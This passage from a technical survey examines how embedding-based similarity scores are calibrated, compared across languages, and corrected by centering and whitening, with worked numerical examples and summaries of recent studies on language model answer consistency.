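Encoder R gave the two bird sentences a cosine of 0.75 and the two video game sentences 0.90, although people rated the bird pair higher, at 1 against 0.8. A monotone function has to score the second pair at least as high as the first, so the best possible result is a tie, and isotonic regression gives both pairs 0.9. A function that reversed their order would also reverse the order of any other pairs with those cosines, including ones that R had ranked correctly.

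Calibration reduces the disagreement between encoders but doesn't eliminate it. The average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. Tacheny also checked which pair each encoder scored higher in every combination of two test pairs. The encoders disagreed in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, depending on which ones he compared. Ye and colleagues' two encoders had a rank correlation of 0.784, which corresponds to disagreement in roughly a fifth of cases if the scores are close to normally distributed. Their pairs had already passed a similarity filter, which makes them harder to rank than the STS pairs. A language model's answers to a single question are probably hard to rank for the same reason.

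A calibration function takes only the cosine as its input, so it can't correct for text length or generic wording. If two pairs are equally similar in meaning but one has a higher cosine because its texts are longer, that pair will usually still have the higher score after calibration.

A monotone function preserves the order of individual pairs but not necessarily the order of group means. Suppose one model's answers have pairwise cosines of 0.70 and 0.98, and another model's are all at 0.86. The mean pairwise cosine, H, is 0.84 for the first model and 0.86 for the second. After calibration with the steep sigmoid from the example above, the averages are 0.41 and 0.35, so the first model now looks more repetitive. Two encoders that rank all pairs identically can therefore still rank the models' repetitiveness differently. Calibration can resolve this only if it is based on human ratings that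 suit the question.

### A scale that belongs to its ratings

Tacheny applied the functions fitted on the STS Benchmark to two other collections. In SICK-R, people rated 9,927 sentence pairs for relatedness from 1 to 5. He also used 5,231 pairs from STR-2022, where annotators repeatedly picked the most and least related of four pairs. The calibrated scores were too low on both collections, with a calibration error of 0.064 to 0.111 on SICK-R and 0.079 to 0.140 on STR-2022. For the first three encoders in the table, the error was larger after calibration than with raw cosines. All-mpnet's error on STR-2022 rose from 0.046 to about 0.14.

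Tacheny suggests that people use the two scales differently. Two sentences can be closely related without meaning the same thing, so people can rate their relatedness higher than their similarity. He also notes that the sentences and the mix of pairs changed along with the instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. The encoders were still comparable with one another, as the average difference between their scores fell from 0.169 to at most 0.078 on SICK-R and from 0.232 to at most 0.085 on STR-2022.

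A calibrated score of 0.8 thus means "people would rate this pair about 0.8" only for texts and instructions like those used to fit the calibration. Chatbot answers are very different from the STS sentences. Only 15 of the 2,758 texts in the test set contained more than one sentence, and Tacheny embedded those sentence by sentence and combined the results. To express the similarity of a model's answers on a human scale, a researcher would need human ratings of pairs of such answers, with separate ratings for each language pair if the answers are in different languages.

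A study that needs only a cut-off can sometimes set one without ratings. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) looks for pieces of code that do the same job and has four separate checks of whether two pieces are compatible. It sets each encoder's threshold as high as possible without losing any pair that passes the checks. The thresholds differed by a factor of 1.73, so a single threshold would not work for all the encoders. Few studies of chatbot answers have an independent check of this kind.

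### What a study should report

Readers need the encoder's exact name and version to interpret a score, because an update can change the distribution of similarity scores, as version 1.5 of BGE did. They also need to know what text the researchers added to the input, because the same two texts can have different cosines with one encoder depending on that addition. E5 requires "query: " or "passage: " at the start of each text, and its developers recommend "query: " for both texts when comparing them for similarity. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) lists prefixes for search queries, documents, classification and clustering. Other encoders accept a whole instruction in ordinary language.

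*One prompt is not enough* (2026) criticises the standard benchmark, MTEB, for using a single instruction to test encoders that are sensitive to its wording. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) measured how instructions change the cosine between a query and its correct match. With a small Qwen encoder, most search instructions lowered the cosine on a set of exam questions. On translated sentences, relevant instructions left it almost unchanged and the others lowered it. These effects varied between encoders, so there is no general correction for a missing or different instruction.

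A study should repeat its main result with at least one unrelated encoder. The scores will usually change, but the conclusion may not. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that its diversity scores changed substantially with the encoder, but generated text was less diverse than the training data with every encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues used a Google encoder, embeddinggemma-300m, to repeat their comparison of prompt wordings. Each of the five rewordings increased diversity in 81.5% to 96.3% of the comparisons, compared with 79.6% to 91.7% with the original OpenAI encoder. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that the correlations between cosine similarity and other measures of similarity between answers were largely the same with three encoders.

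Changing the encoder can also affect how well a measure works. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested diversity measures on simulated embeddings. The mean pairwise distance, which is closely related to H, met the paper's standard with 384 dimensions but not with 256 or 1,024.

Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence if they share a bias. If two encoders both give longer texts higher cosines, both will make a model with long answers look repetitive. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) handles this problem better than most papers. It compares how much language models and people repeat themselves in 13 languages, and re-embeds all 448,500 texts with two further encoders. One of them, BGE-M3, is unrelated to any of the models studied. Measured with BGE-M3, the models were more repetitive than people in every language and in 285 of 299 combinations of model and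 language.

The paper also used a measure that needs no encoder, the proportion of four-character sequences that two texts share. It gave the same direction of difference as the original encoder in 97.7% of the combinations. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but limiting their length reduced the difference under BGE-M3 only from 0.143 to 0.134. These checks make it unlikely that the choice of encoder produced the result, but they cover only repetition within a single model. The paper's comparison between different models still uses only one encoder.

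## Comparing texts in different languages

A multilingual encoder places texts in many languages in one space, so researchers can compare a model's answers in two languages. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) asked two models about nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border, and measured the cosine distance between the Chinese and English answers to each question. The distance tended to be larger for communities whose identity the models reduced to a single country. Sun and colleagues caution that differences in length or subtopic would also increase the distance. The language pair itself is unlikely to have produced the pattern, because every comparison was between Chinese and English and any effect of the pair would have been about the same for all nine communities.

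A study that compares several language pairs lacks this protection. If the cosine between a model's answers is 0.74 for Spanish and English but 0.62 for Hindi and English, the model may be less consistent in Hindi, or the encoder may simply give Hindi–English pairs lower scores.

### How language affects the cosine

The account of anisotropy divided an embedding into a part that all texts share and an individual part. Suppose that there is also a language part, which is the same for every text in a given language. Let a and b be the squared lengths of the shared part and the language part, and let all the parts be at right angles, including the language parts of two different languages. If r is the cosine between the individual parts, the cosine between two texts is

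a + b + (1 − a − b)r

when they are in the same language, and

a + (1 − a − b)r

when they are not. The encoder may also align some languages better than others, which makes r lower for some translations. The following table uses invented values, with a and b both 0.2.

| Pair | r | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| English text / English paraphrase | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| English text / Spanish translation | 0.9 | 0.74 |
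| English text / Hindi translation | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated texts, both English | 0 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated texts, English and Hindi | 0 | 0.20 |

The first three pairs all have the same meaning. The drop from 0.94 to 0.74 comes from the part of the embedding that encodes language, and the drop from 0.74 to 0.62 comes from the weaker alignment of Hindi. A model that gave the same answer in all three languages would look least consistent in Hindi.

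Training on translations does not necessarily remove the language part of an embedding. If the network has to find an English text's translation among Hindi candidates only, the language parts add the same amount to every cosine, which doesn't affect the contrastive loss. The loss penalises the language part only if some of the wrong candidates are also in English, because the shared language raises their cosines with the English text.

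Alignment is uneven partly because encoders have seen far more text in some languages than in others. *Detecting Languages Unintelligible to Multilingual Models through Local Structure Probes* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022) uses the similarity between a text and its English translation as a sign of how well an encoder represents the text's language. The paper tests three encoders on 350 mostly low-resource languages (those with little text or few datasets available) and proposes a check that needs no translations. The check takes 1,000 texts in one language, swaps neighbouring letters in a copy of each, and tests whether the copies can still be matched to the originals using their embeddings. If heavier scrambling does not steadily make the matching worse, the encoder probably represents the language poorly. The three encoders are old and had no contrastive training for comparing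 texts, so the results for particular languages may not apply to current encoders, but the check itself would.

### A floor and a ceiling for each language pair

In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026; a different Sun) estimate how an encoder treats each pair of languages and rescale its scores accordingly. They gave six language models 500 questions from each of three collections, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, giving 21 language pairs. The models had to write out their reasoning in numbered steps. For the main analysis, the researchers removed questions on which another language model judged any of the reasoning invalid, then kept only pairs in which both answers were correct.

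For languages A and B, the floor is the average cosine between unrelated sentences:

floor = average of cos(u, v),

where u is a sentence from the reasoning in A and v is a sentence from the reasoning in B on a different question. Sun and colleagues drew up to 10,000 such pairs. For the ceiling, they had a language model translate up to 500 sentences in each direction, and they took a high value of the cosine between sentence and translation:

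ceiling = 90th percentile of cos(u, translation of u).

The maximum would depend too much on a few unusually literal translations. They also kept the ceiling at least 0.10 above the floor and no higher than 0.98. A raw cosine c between two sentences then becomes

calibrated score = (c − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Unlike the calibration to human ratings in the previous section, this method needs no ratings.

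The sentence embeddings came from LaBSE, a widely used encoder for comparing sentences across languages. The answers came from Claude Opus 4.6 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Across the language pairs, the floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 and the ceilings from 0.912 to 0.968. The table applies the formula to two imaginary language pairs with floors and ceilings in these ranges.

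| Raw cosine | Floor 0.16, ceiling 0.92 | Floor 0.38, ceiling 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

A cosine of 0.60 is above the middle of the scale for the first pair, (0.60 − 0.16)/0.76 = 0.58, but well below it for the second, (0.60 − 0.38)/0.58 = 0.38. A cosine of 0.40 indicates some similarity in the first pair and almost none in the second.

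The ceiling was 0.962 for English and Spanish, 0.929 for English and Hindi, and 0.912 for Hindi and Chinese, which confirms that translations align more closely in some language pairs than in others. Similarity to English can therefore be about 0.03 lower for Hindi than for Spanish even when the sentences are translations of each other, although poorer translations into Hindi may account for some of this gap.

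The floors are harder to explain. If LaBSE's embeddings had a large language part, unrelated sentences would score higher when both are in English than when one is in another language. Sun and colleagues report these floors for two other models on the three collections. In four of the six cases, the English–English floor was within the range of the floors between English and the other languages, and in two it was slightly below. The language part must therefore be small in LaBSE, at least for English. A possible explanation is that the part shared by all languages is larger in some of them. The floor would then be √(a₁a₂), as in the earlier formula for shared parts of unequal size, and two languages with large shared parts would have a high floor even if they don't especially resemble each other.

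Floors and ceilings also depend on the texts and the encoder. With LaBSE and the same model, the floors ranged from 0.292 to 0.352 on SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems, where even unrelated solutions may have much in common. On StrategyQA, where LaBSE's floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381, the floors ranged only from 0.008 to 0.022 for BGE-M3 and from 0.046 to 0.055 for a small multilingual MiniLM encoder, so correcting the floor changes little with these two encoders. A few thousand random pairs are enough to check whether a correction is necessary.

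### Whole answers and their steps

Sun and colleagues used the calibrated sentence scores to compare reasoning step by step. To score a pair of steps, they found each sentence's best match in the other step, averaged the match scores in each direction, and took the harmonic mean of the two averages. They then scored the two answers the same way, matching steps instead of sentences.

As an invented example, suppose that an English answer has three steps and its Hindi counterpart has two. The English steps' best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, an average of 0.67, because the Hindi answer has nothing like the third step. The two Hindi steps' best matches score 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. The step-level similarity is

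2 × 0.67 × 0.85 / (0.67 + 0.85) = 0.75.

For comparison, they also computed the cosine between the embeddings of the two whole answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, the average whole-answer cosine ranged from 0.770 to 0.857, and the average step-level similarity from 0.502 to 0.629. A separate score, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures whether matching steps come in the same order. Its average ranged from 0.307 to 0.470.

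The gap between the first two ranges is not evidence in itself. The whole-answer cosine is uncalibrated, and it was computed with BGE-M3 because LaBSE accepts at most 256 tokens and would have cut off many answers. When Sun and colleagues computed the step-level similarity of Claude Opus 4.6's answers with other encoders, the average gap changed from 0.207 to 0.225 with BGE-M3 and to 0.125 with MiniLM. They therefore rely on comparing ranks.

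Within each combination of model, collection and language pair, they took the quarter of answer pairs with the highest whole-answer cosines. Between 52.1% and 67.3% of these pairs were not in the top quarter for step-level similarity. The figure would be 75% if the two measures were unrelated and zero if they ranked the pairs identically. The average rank correlation between the measures was 0.21 to 0.45, so the whole-answer cosine contains a little information about the steps. When BGE-M3 was used for both measures, 50.1% to 60.9% of the pairs were still outside the top quarter for step-level similarity, so the use of two encoders does not explain the mismatch.

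Calibration could affect this result, because taking harmonic means after the rescaling can change the order of two answer pairs. Sun and colleagues argue that it can't, because calibration applies the same rising function to every score in a language pair, but that only preserves the order of single cosines. With the second imaginary language pair above, averages of 0.90 and 0.50 have a higher harmonic mean than averages of 0.63 and 0.63 before calibration (0.64 against 0.63), but a lower one afterwards (0.34 against 0.43). The effect is probably small in practice, since Sun and colleagues obtained the same percentages, to within 0.01 points, when they converted the scores of three of the combinations back to the uncalibrated scale.

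The cosine between two whole answers can change little when the reasoning in one of them is altered. One test compared a five-step English explanation of whether Aristotle could have used a laptop with a Chinese translation, giving a whole-answer cosine of 0.851 and a step-level similarity of 0.827. When vaguer historical claims replaced the concrete comparisons of dates in the Chinese version, the cosine fell only to 0.779, but the step-level similarity fell to 0.366. Reversing the steps hardly affected either measure, but it changed the order score from 0.960 to −0.964.

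### Is the difference due to the language?

A model may also reason differently when someone asks the same question twice in one language. To account for this, Sun and colleagues had a language model reword about 100 English questions from each collection, using as few of the original words as possible, and gave the reworded questions to GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the 337 cases they could compare, the step-level similarity between the two English answers was on average 0.090 higher than between the original English answer and those in other languages. It was higher in 272 of these cases, and the average difference was between 0.041 and 0.136 for each model on each of the three collections.

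This comparison does depend on the calibration, because it uses scores from different language pairs. Sun and colleagues estimated the English–English ceiling from paraphrases, since a translation from English into English would be the same sentence. They put a raw cosine of 0.60 through the formula for each pair. The calibrated score for the English–English pair was at most 0.024 higher than the average for the others. Subtracting this advantage left differences of 0.046 to 0.124.

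Their test covers differences in the endpoints, but the formula also requires the encoder to behave the same way between those endpoints in every language pair. Suppose two sentences make related but different points and have a calibrated score of 0.5 when both are in English. With LaBSE, the same two points might score 0.4 when one sentence is in Hindi, even if the floor and ceiling are correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate score need not mean the same thing in every language pair, and they advise treating averages across pairs as descriptive only. The control is good evidence that changing the language changes the reasoning more than rewording the question does, but part of the 0.090 may still come from the encoder. They also did not repeat identical prompts, which would have shown how much the answers vary by chance.

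The whole-answer cosine averaged between 0.897 and 0.929 for the two English answers, and between 0.790 and 0.814 across languages. This difference of about 0.11 is larger than the one for steps, but without a floor and a ceiling for whole answers, it is unclear how much of it is due to the models. There is some reason to suspect the encoder, because Claude Opus 4.6's ranking of language pairs by whole-answer cosine was much the same on all three collections, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.98, compared with 0.11 to 0.55 for step-level similarity. If the encoder largely determined the ranking, the ranking would hardly depend on the questions, but the same pattern could appear if the model's answers were consistently more alike in some pairs of languages.

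Two language pairs can switch order when similarity is measured between steps instead of whole answers. On StrategyQA, English and Spanish had the highest whole-answer cosine of all pairs (0.882), and Arabic and Hindi had one of the lower ones (0.798). By step-level similarity, Arabic and Hindi ranked second (0.622), ahead of English and Spanish (0.602).

The best support for the step-level measure comes from human judgements. Bilingual annotators compared 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of answers from Claude Opus 4.6. Without seeing any scores, they judged whether the reasoning in each pair was the same, partially different or substantially different. Their judgements had rank correlations with step-level similarity of 0.37 for Chinese and 0.44 for Spanish, but only −0.07 and 0.03 with the whole-answer cosine. The difference between the two measures was significant for both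 language pairs (p = 0.007). The sample covered the usual range of both measures, so the choice of pairs does not explain the near-zero correlations. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and nobody has tested other models or pairs without English in this way. Still, the result is a clear reason not to use a whole-answer cosine to show that a model reasons similarly in two languages.

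### Means, z-scores and margins

Other corrections need no translations. One is to subtract each language's average embedding before computing the cosine:

cos(x − m_A, y − m_B),

where m_A and m_B are the averages for the two languages. In the model with three parts, this removes the shared part and the language part, so that only r remains. The English paraphrase and the Spanish translation in the first table would then both score 0.9. The Hindi translation would score 0.7, because subtracting an average does nothing about weak alignment.

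The average subtracted for each language should not come from the answers under study. If a model adds the same warning to all its Hindi answers and to none of its English ones, the Hindi average will include the warning, and subtracting it will remove a difference that the study should have found. Averages from a separate collection of translated texts avoid this problem, but only if those texts resemble the answers in length and style.

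A z-score expresses how unusual a cosine is among unrelated texts in the same pair of languages:

z = (c − μ) / σ,

where μ is the floor and σ is the standard deviation of the cosines of unrelated texts. Suppose the two imaginary language pairs have standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.08. A cosine of 0.60 then has a z-score of 3.7 in the first and 2.8 in the second. But cosines at the ceiling have z-scores of 6.3 and 7.3, so equally good translations still score differently. A z-score can help to show that two answers are more similar than unrelated ones. It does not show how close they come to having the same meaning.

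The margin score compares a pair with its closest competitors. In the ratio form that Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Chandomitra*, take from earlier work by Mikel Artetxe and Holger Schwenk, it is

margin = cos(x, y) / [(N(x) + N(y))/2],

where N(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbours in the other language. If a pair has a cosine of 0.60 and the two averages are 0.40 and 0.44, the margin is 0.60/0.42 = 1.43. With averages of 0.60 and 0.64, it is 0.97, so the two texts are no closer than either usually is to its neighbours. This lowers the scores of hubs, and it also adjusts for language pairs with generally high cosines.

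Margins suit finding translations in a large collection, where the goal is to pick the best candidate, but they can do worse than the plain cosine at measuring how much meaning two texts share. Jagadeeshan and colleagues had annotators rate how well 1,000 Sanskrit verses, many of them written by language models, preserved the meaning of an English text. They fine-tuned BGE-M3 on English–Sanskrit translations and compared several measures with the ratings.

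| Measure | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, converted to an angle | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Margin score | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Translation into English, then BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.16 |

BERTScore measures similarity by matching the token vectors of two texts. Converting cosine similarity to an angle raised the Pearson correlation by only 0.02. The margin probably did badly because it depends on the rest of the collection. A poor translation can have a high margin if nothing else is close, and a good translation can have a low one if the collection contains many similar verses. Margins would have the same problem with a set of model answers to one question, because each answer's nearest neighbours would be other answers to that question. However, the test involved only one language pair, so it doesn't show whether margins make scores more comparable across language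 pairs, which is the main reason to use them here.

### Translating everything into one language first

Translation removes the language difference before the comparison. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, define a model's consistency in a language as

consistency = average over questions of E(English answer, translated answer),

where E is any measure that compares two English texts. They did not use embeddings for E. Instead, a language model split each answer into single claims and checked how many of them the other answer supported, in both directions, and they combined the two shares with a harmonic mean.

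In one example, Llama-3 8B answered a question about Mendel's laws of inheritance in both English and Hindi. The English answer gave three laws in 365 words. The Hindi answer had 85 words after translation, left out much of the information and contradicted the English answer. Checking claims in both directions matters because a short, vague answer can omit most of the other answer's content even when all its claims are supported.

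Translation adds errors. To estimate them, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish, where a perfect procedure would score 1. These scores also reflect mistakes by the model that checks the claims, and errors from two translations, while the real comparison needs only one. Native speakers also rated how well translations of the models' answers preserved the information, and the average was 4.26 out of 5.

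The differences between languages were much larger than these errors. Llama-3.1-8B had an average consistency of 0.45 in languages that use the Latin script and 0.14 in those with Indic scripts such as Hindi and Tamil, compared with 0.73 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's smaller gap of 0.11 is harder to interpret, since the translation of Tamil alone could account for a good part of it. Two English answers to the same question would not agree perfectly either, so a low score does not show how much of the disagreement is due to the language. A control with reworded English questions, like the one in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, would help here too.

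Researchers can also translate the texts into one language and embed the translations. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, studied how two small DeepSeek models begin their reasoning on 30 competition mathematics problems. To compare each language with English, they embedded the original text with a multilingual encoder, and also translated everything into English and embedded it with all-mpnet-base-v2. With both methods, the reasoning in Vietnamese and Tagalog was less similar to the English reasoning than the reasoning in German, Italian and Portuguese was. Bajpai and Chakraborty conclude that neither the encoder nor the translation can explain the difference.

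Agreement between the two methods makes an encoder effect less likely, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because languages with little training data tend to have both poorer embeddings and poorer translations. The comparison also used segments with equal numbers of tokens. Language models usually need more tokens to express the same content in languages with little training data, so the first 32 tokens in Tagalog may cover less of the solution than the first 32 in English. The models also often switched to English partway through, especially in Vietnamese and Tagalog, so some of the later text was not in the language being studied.

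### Agreement on answers

When questions have fixed options, a researcher can check directly whether a model chooses the same option in both languages. Raw agreement is misleading, however, because a model that is nearly always right in both languages will nearly always agree with itself. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, therefore use a measure that corrects for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

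κₚ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The observed agreement is the probability that the model picks the same option in both languages, averaged over the questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities it gives to the correct option in the two languages, and there are C options, then

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(C − 1).

The first term is the chance that both answers are correct. The second is the chance that both are wrong and match, assuming all wrong options are equally likely. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions in English and 60% in Hindi, and gives the same answer in both languages on 70% of them. The expected agreement is 0.48 + 0.08/3 = 0.51, and κₚ is 0.39. A second model is right on 95% in each language and gives the same answer on 92%. Its expected agreement is 0.90, and κₚ is 0.17. The second model answers users more consistently across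 the two languages, but its mistakes in them have less in common.

The older Cohen's kappa corrects only for how often each option occurs. Mishra and colleagues compare the two on six questions with three options, where each set of answers has one mistake and the sets agree on five questions. Cohen's kappa is 0.71, and κₚ is 0.43 by the full formula. (The paper gives 0.45 because its calculation leaves out the second term of the expected agreement.)

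Mishra and colleagues tested eight models on the same multiple-choice questions in 20 languages. Larger and more accurate models agreed with themselves more across languages, as measured by κₚ, and agreement was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Each model also tended to agree more with itself in another language than with other models in the same language. These results can't come from the geometry of embeddings, because the method doesn't use an encoder. κₚ uses the probabilities of all the options, though, so two sets of answers can have the same first choice for every question and still get a negative score if the model was unsure and its second choices differed. In one of the paper's examples, the first choices are identical but κₚ is −0.13. Studies that use κₚ should therefore also report raw agreement and accuracy.

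Agreement on answers does not show agreement in reasoning, since all the pairs that the bilingual annotators judged had reached the same correct answer. A model can also be wrong when its answers and reasoning agree closely across languages. Sun and colleagues give the example of a StrategyQA question about whether Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency. The reference answer is yes, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages, for the same reason each time. Its answers had a whole-answer cosine of 0.887 and a step-level similarity of 0.756, both well above its averages for correct answers.

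## Centering and whitening the embeddings

Researchers can calibrate cosines after computing them, but they can also change the embeddings first so that unrelated texts no longer score high. The simplest way is to subtract an average embedding, as in the comparison of languages. More complex methods also even out the variance. These corrections brought BERT's cosines much closer to human ratings, but they help far less with encoders trained to compare texts. They can also reverse a study's result.

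### Centering and removing directions

Centering has two steps: average the embeddings of a reference collection to get m, then subtract m from every embedding. The cosine between two texts becomes

cos(x − m, y − m) = (x − m) · (y − m) / (‖x − m‖ ‖y − m‖).

Subtracting the mean embedding m largely removes the part the embeddings share. After centering, a text near the average has a short vector and an unusual text has a long one, but the cosine divides each vector by its length, so this difference doesn't affect the result. Papers call this division renormalisation.

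Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, also tried removing only the component along the average's direction, u = m/‖m‖:

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

If the estimated average has the right direction but is slightly too short, centering leaves the same small remainder in every embedding. Projecting that direction out of each embedding leaves no remainder, but it also erases any differences between embeddings along that direction.

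Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, went a step further with word vectors:

1. Subtract the average vector.
2. Find the principal directions u₁, u₂, … of the centered vectors, ordered by variance.
3. Remove each vector's components along the first D directions: x′ = x − (u₁ · x)u₁ − … − (u_D · x)u_D, where x is already centered.

Mu and Viswanath remove the D directions with the most variance, whereas data compression keeps them. As a rule of thumb, they set D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, so three directions for vectors of 300 numbers. They found that a word's position along the top two directions depended heavily on how common the word was, so removing those directions discards a good deal of information about frequency.

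### Whitening, with a worked example

Whitening keeps all directions but gives them equal variance. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, describe the procedure as follows, and *WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses the same formula:

1. Compute the average m and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together.
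2. Decompose it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each one.
3. Replace each embedding, written as a row, by (x − m)UΛ^(−1/2). This expresses the centered embedding in terms of the principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

Su and colleagues also tried keeping only the first 256 of the 768 coordinates.

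For example, four texts might have the two-dimensional embeddings A = (10, 8), B = (8, 10), C = (2, 4) and D = (4, 2). Their average is (6, 6), so the centered vectors are (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −4). Each dimension has a variance of (16 + 4 + 16 + 4)/4 = 10, and the covariance is (8 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 8. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10), and the embeddings have a variance of 10 + 8 = 18 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and 10 − 8 = 2 along (1, −1)/√2.

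For A, the coordinates along these directions are (4 + 2)/√2 = √18 and (4 − 2)/√2 = √2. Dividing by the standard deviations, √18 and √2, gives (1, 1). In the same way, B becomes (1, −1), C becomes (−1, −1) and D becomes (−1, 1).

| Pair | Raw | Centered | Top direction removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / B | 0.98 | 0.80 | −1 | 0 |
| A / C | 0.91 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A / D | 0.98 | −0.80 | 1 | 0 |

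Suppose the higher-variance direction separates texts about cooking (A and B) from texts about football (C and D), and the other direction separates formal texts (A and D) from casual ones (B and C). Centering then makes A most similar to B, the other cooking text. Removing the higher-variance direction makes A most similar to D, the other formal text, and whitening makes A equally similar to B and D. Any of these results could be right for some study, but the covariance matrix contains no information about which direction matters.

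### Flow-based normalisation

Shortly before the whitening papers, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, had proposed a more flexible method for BERT. A normalising flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function. It turns each embedding x into a new vector z = g(x), and training adjusts g until the new vectors look like samples from a standard normal distribution, which is the same in every direction. The quantity to maximise is the average over texts of

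log p(z) + log |det ∂g/∂x|,

where p is the density of the normal distribution. The first term is highest when z is at the origin, so on its own it would lead the network to squeeze all texts together there. The second term measures how much g expands or shrinks the space around x, and it penalises the squeezing. BERT itself does not change. Whitening can only shift, rotate and stretch the space, whereas a flow can also bend it.

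### The original gains

The first evidence that these methods work all came from STS. Mu and Viswanath represented sentences as averages of word vectors. Their correction raised the average correlation with human ratings from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for Word2Vec.

For BERT and Sentence-BERT, the table gives Spearman correlations averaged over seven datasets, from Su and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Both groups estimated their corrections once from a separate collection of sentences and once from the sentences in each test dataset, without using the human ratings.

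| Encoder and method | No correction | Separate sentences | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, flow | 63.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| BERT, whitening | 63.7 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Sentence-BERT, flow | 74.5 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| Sentence-BERT, whitening | 75.0 | 76.8 | 76.6 |

Whitening did about as well as the flow and didn't require training a network. It raised BERT's average by up to 5.5 points but Sentence-BERT's by less than 2. On SICK-R, the dataset of relatedness ratings, whitening with the test sentences lowered BERT's correlation from 63.8 to 60.6.

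One of Li and colleagues' checks suggests why BERT gained so much. Its raw cosines depended heavily on shared wording. Their correlation with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, was −0.50, compared with −0.25 for the human ratings. After the flow it was −0.28. A small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant". However, *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites a study in which embeddings corrected by the flow did worse than BERT's plain averages when the researchers compared them by distance instead of by cosine.

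### Encoders trained to compare texts

Whitening the embeddings of a contrastive encoder can lower the random-pair baseline but make the ranking worse, so a baseline near zero is no evidence that a correction has worked. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) whitened seven sets of embeddings with ZCA, which rotates the whitened vectors back towards their original positions. The rotation doesn't affect the cosines. For the SimCSE encoder built from BERT, the baseline fell from 0.386 to 0.001, but the correlation with the STS Benchmark ratings also fell, from 0.840 to 0.786. For the SimCSE encoder built from RoBERTa, the correlation fell from 0.845 to 0.811. For GPT-2, whose baseline had been 0.997, the correlation rose from 0.428 to 0.596.

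Ono and colleagues' main interest was a test of social bias that compares the cosines between groups of words. Of 70 results, 12 lost significance after whitening and 10 gained it. They consider the whitened results more reliable. This is convincing for GPT-2, because whitening raised the correlation between its cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62. It is not convincing for SimCSE's RoBERTa, because whitening almost erased the association of musical instruments with pleasant words and of weapons with unpleasant ones, reducing the effect size from 1.47 to 0.15. Ono and colleagues cite such associations as among the most robust in people and treat their absence from GPT-2's raw embeddings as a sign of distortion, so by their standard whitening distorted the RoBERTa embeddings.

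Ren and colleagues tested newer encoders on MMTEB, a multilingual successor to MTEB. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Length of average embedding | Centering | Average direction removed | Centering and top direction removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
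| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening made results worse for every encoder. The milder corrections helped most for encoders whose average embedding was long, meaning that their embeddings had a large part in common. They made almost no difference to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder in Patel and colleagues' study of model answers. Removing a random direction changed nothing, so the gains come from the particular directions the methods remove.

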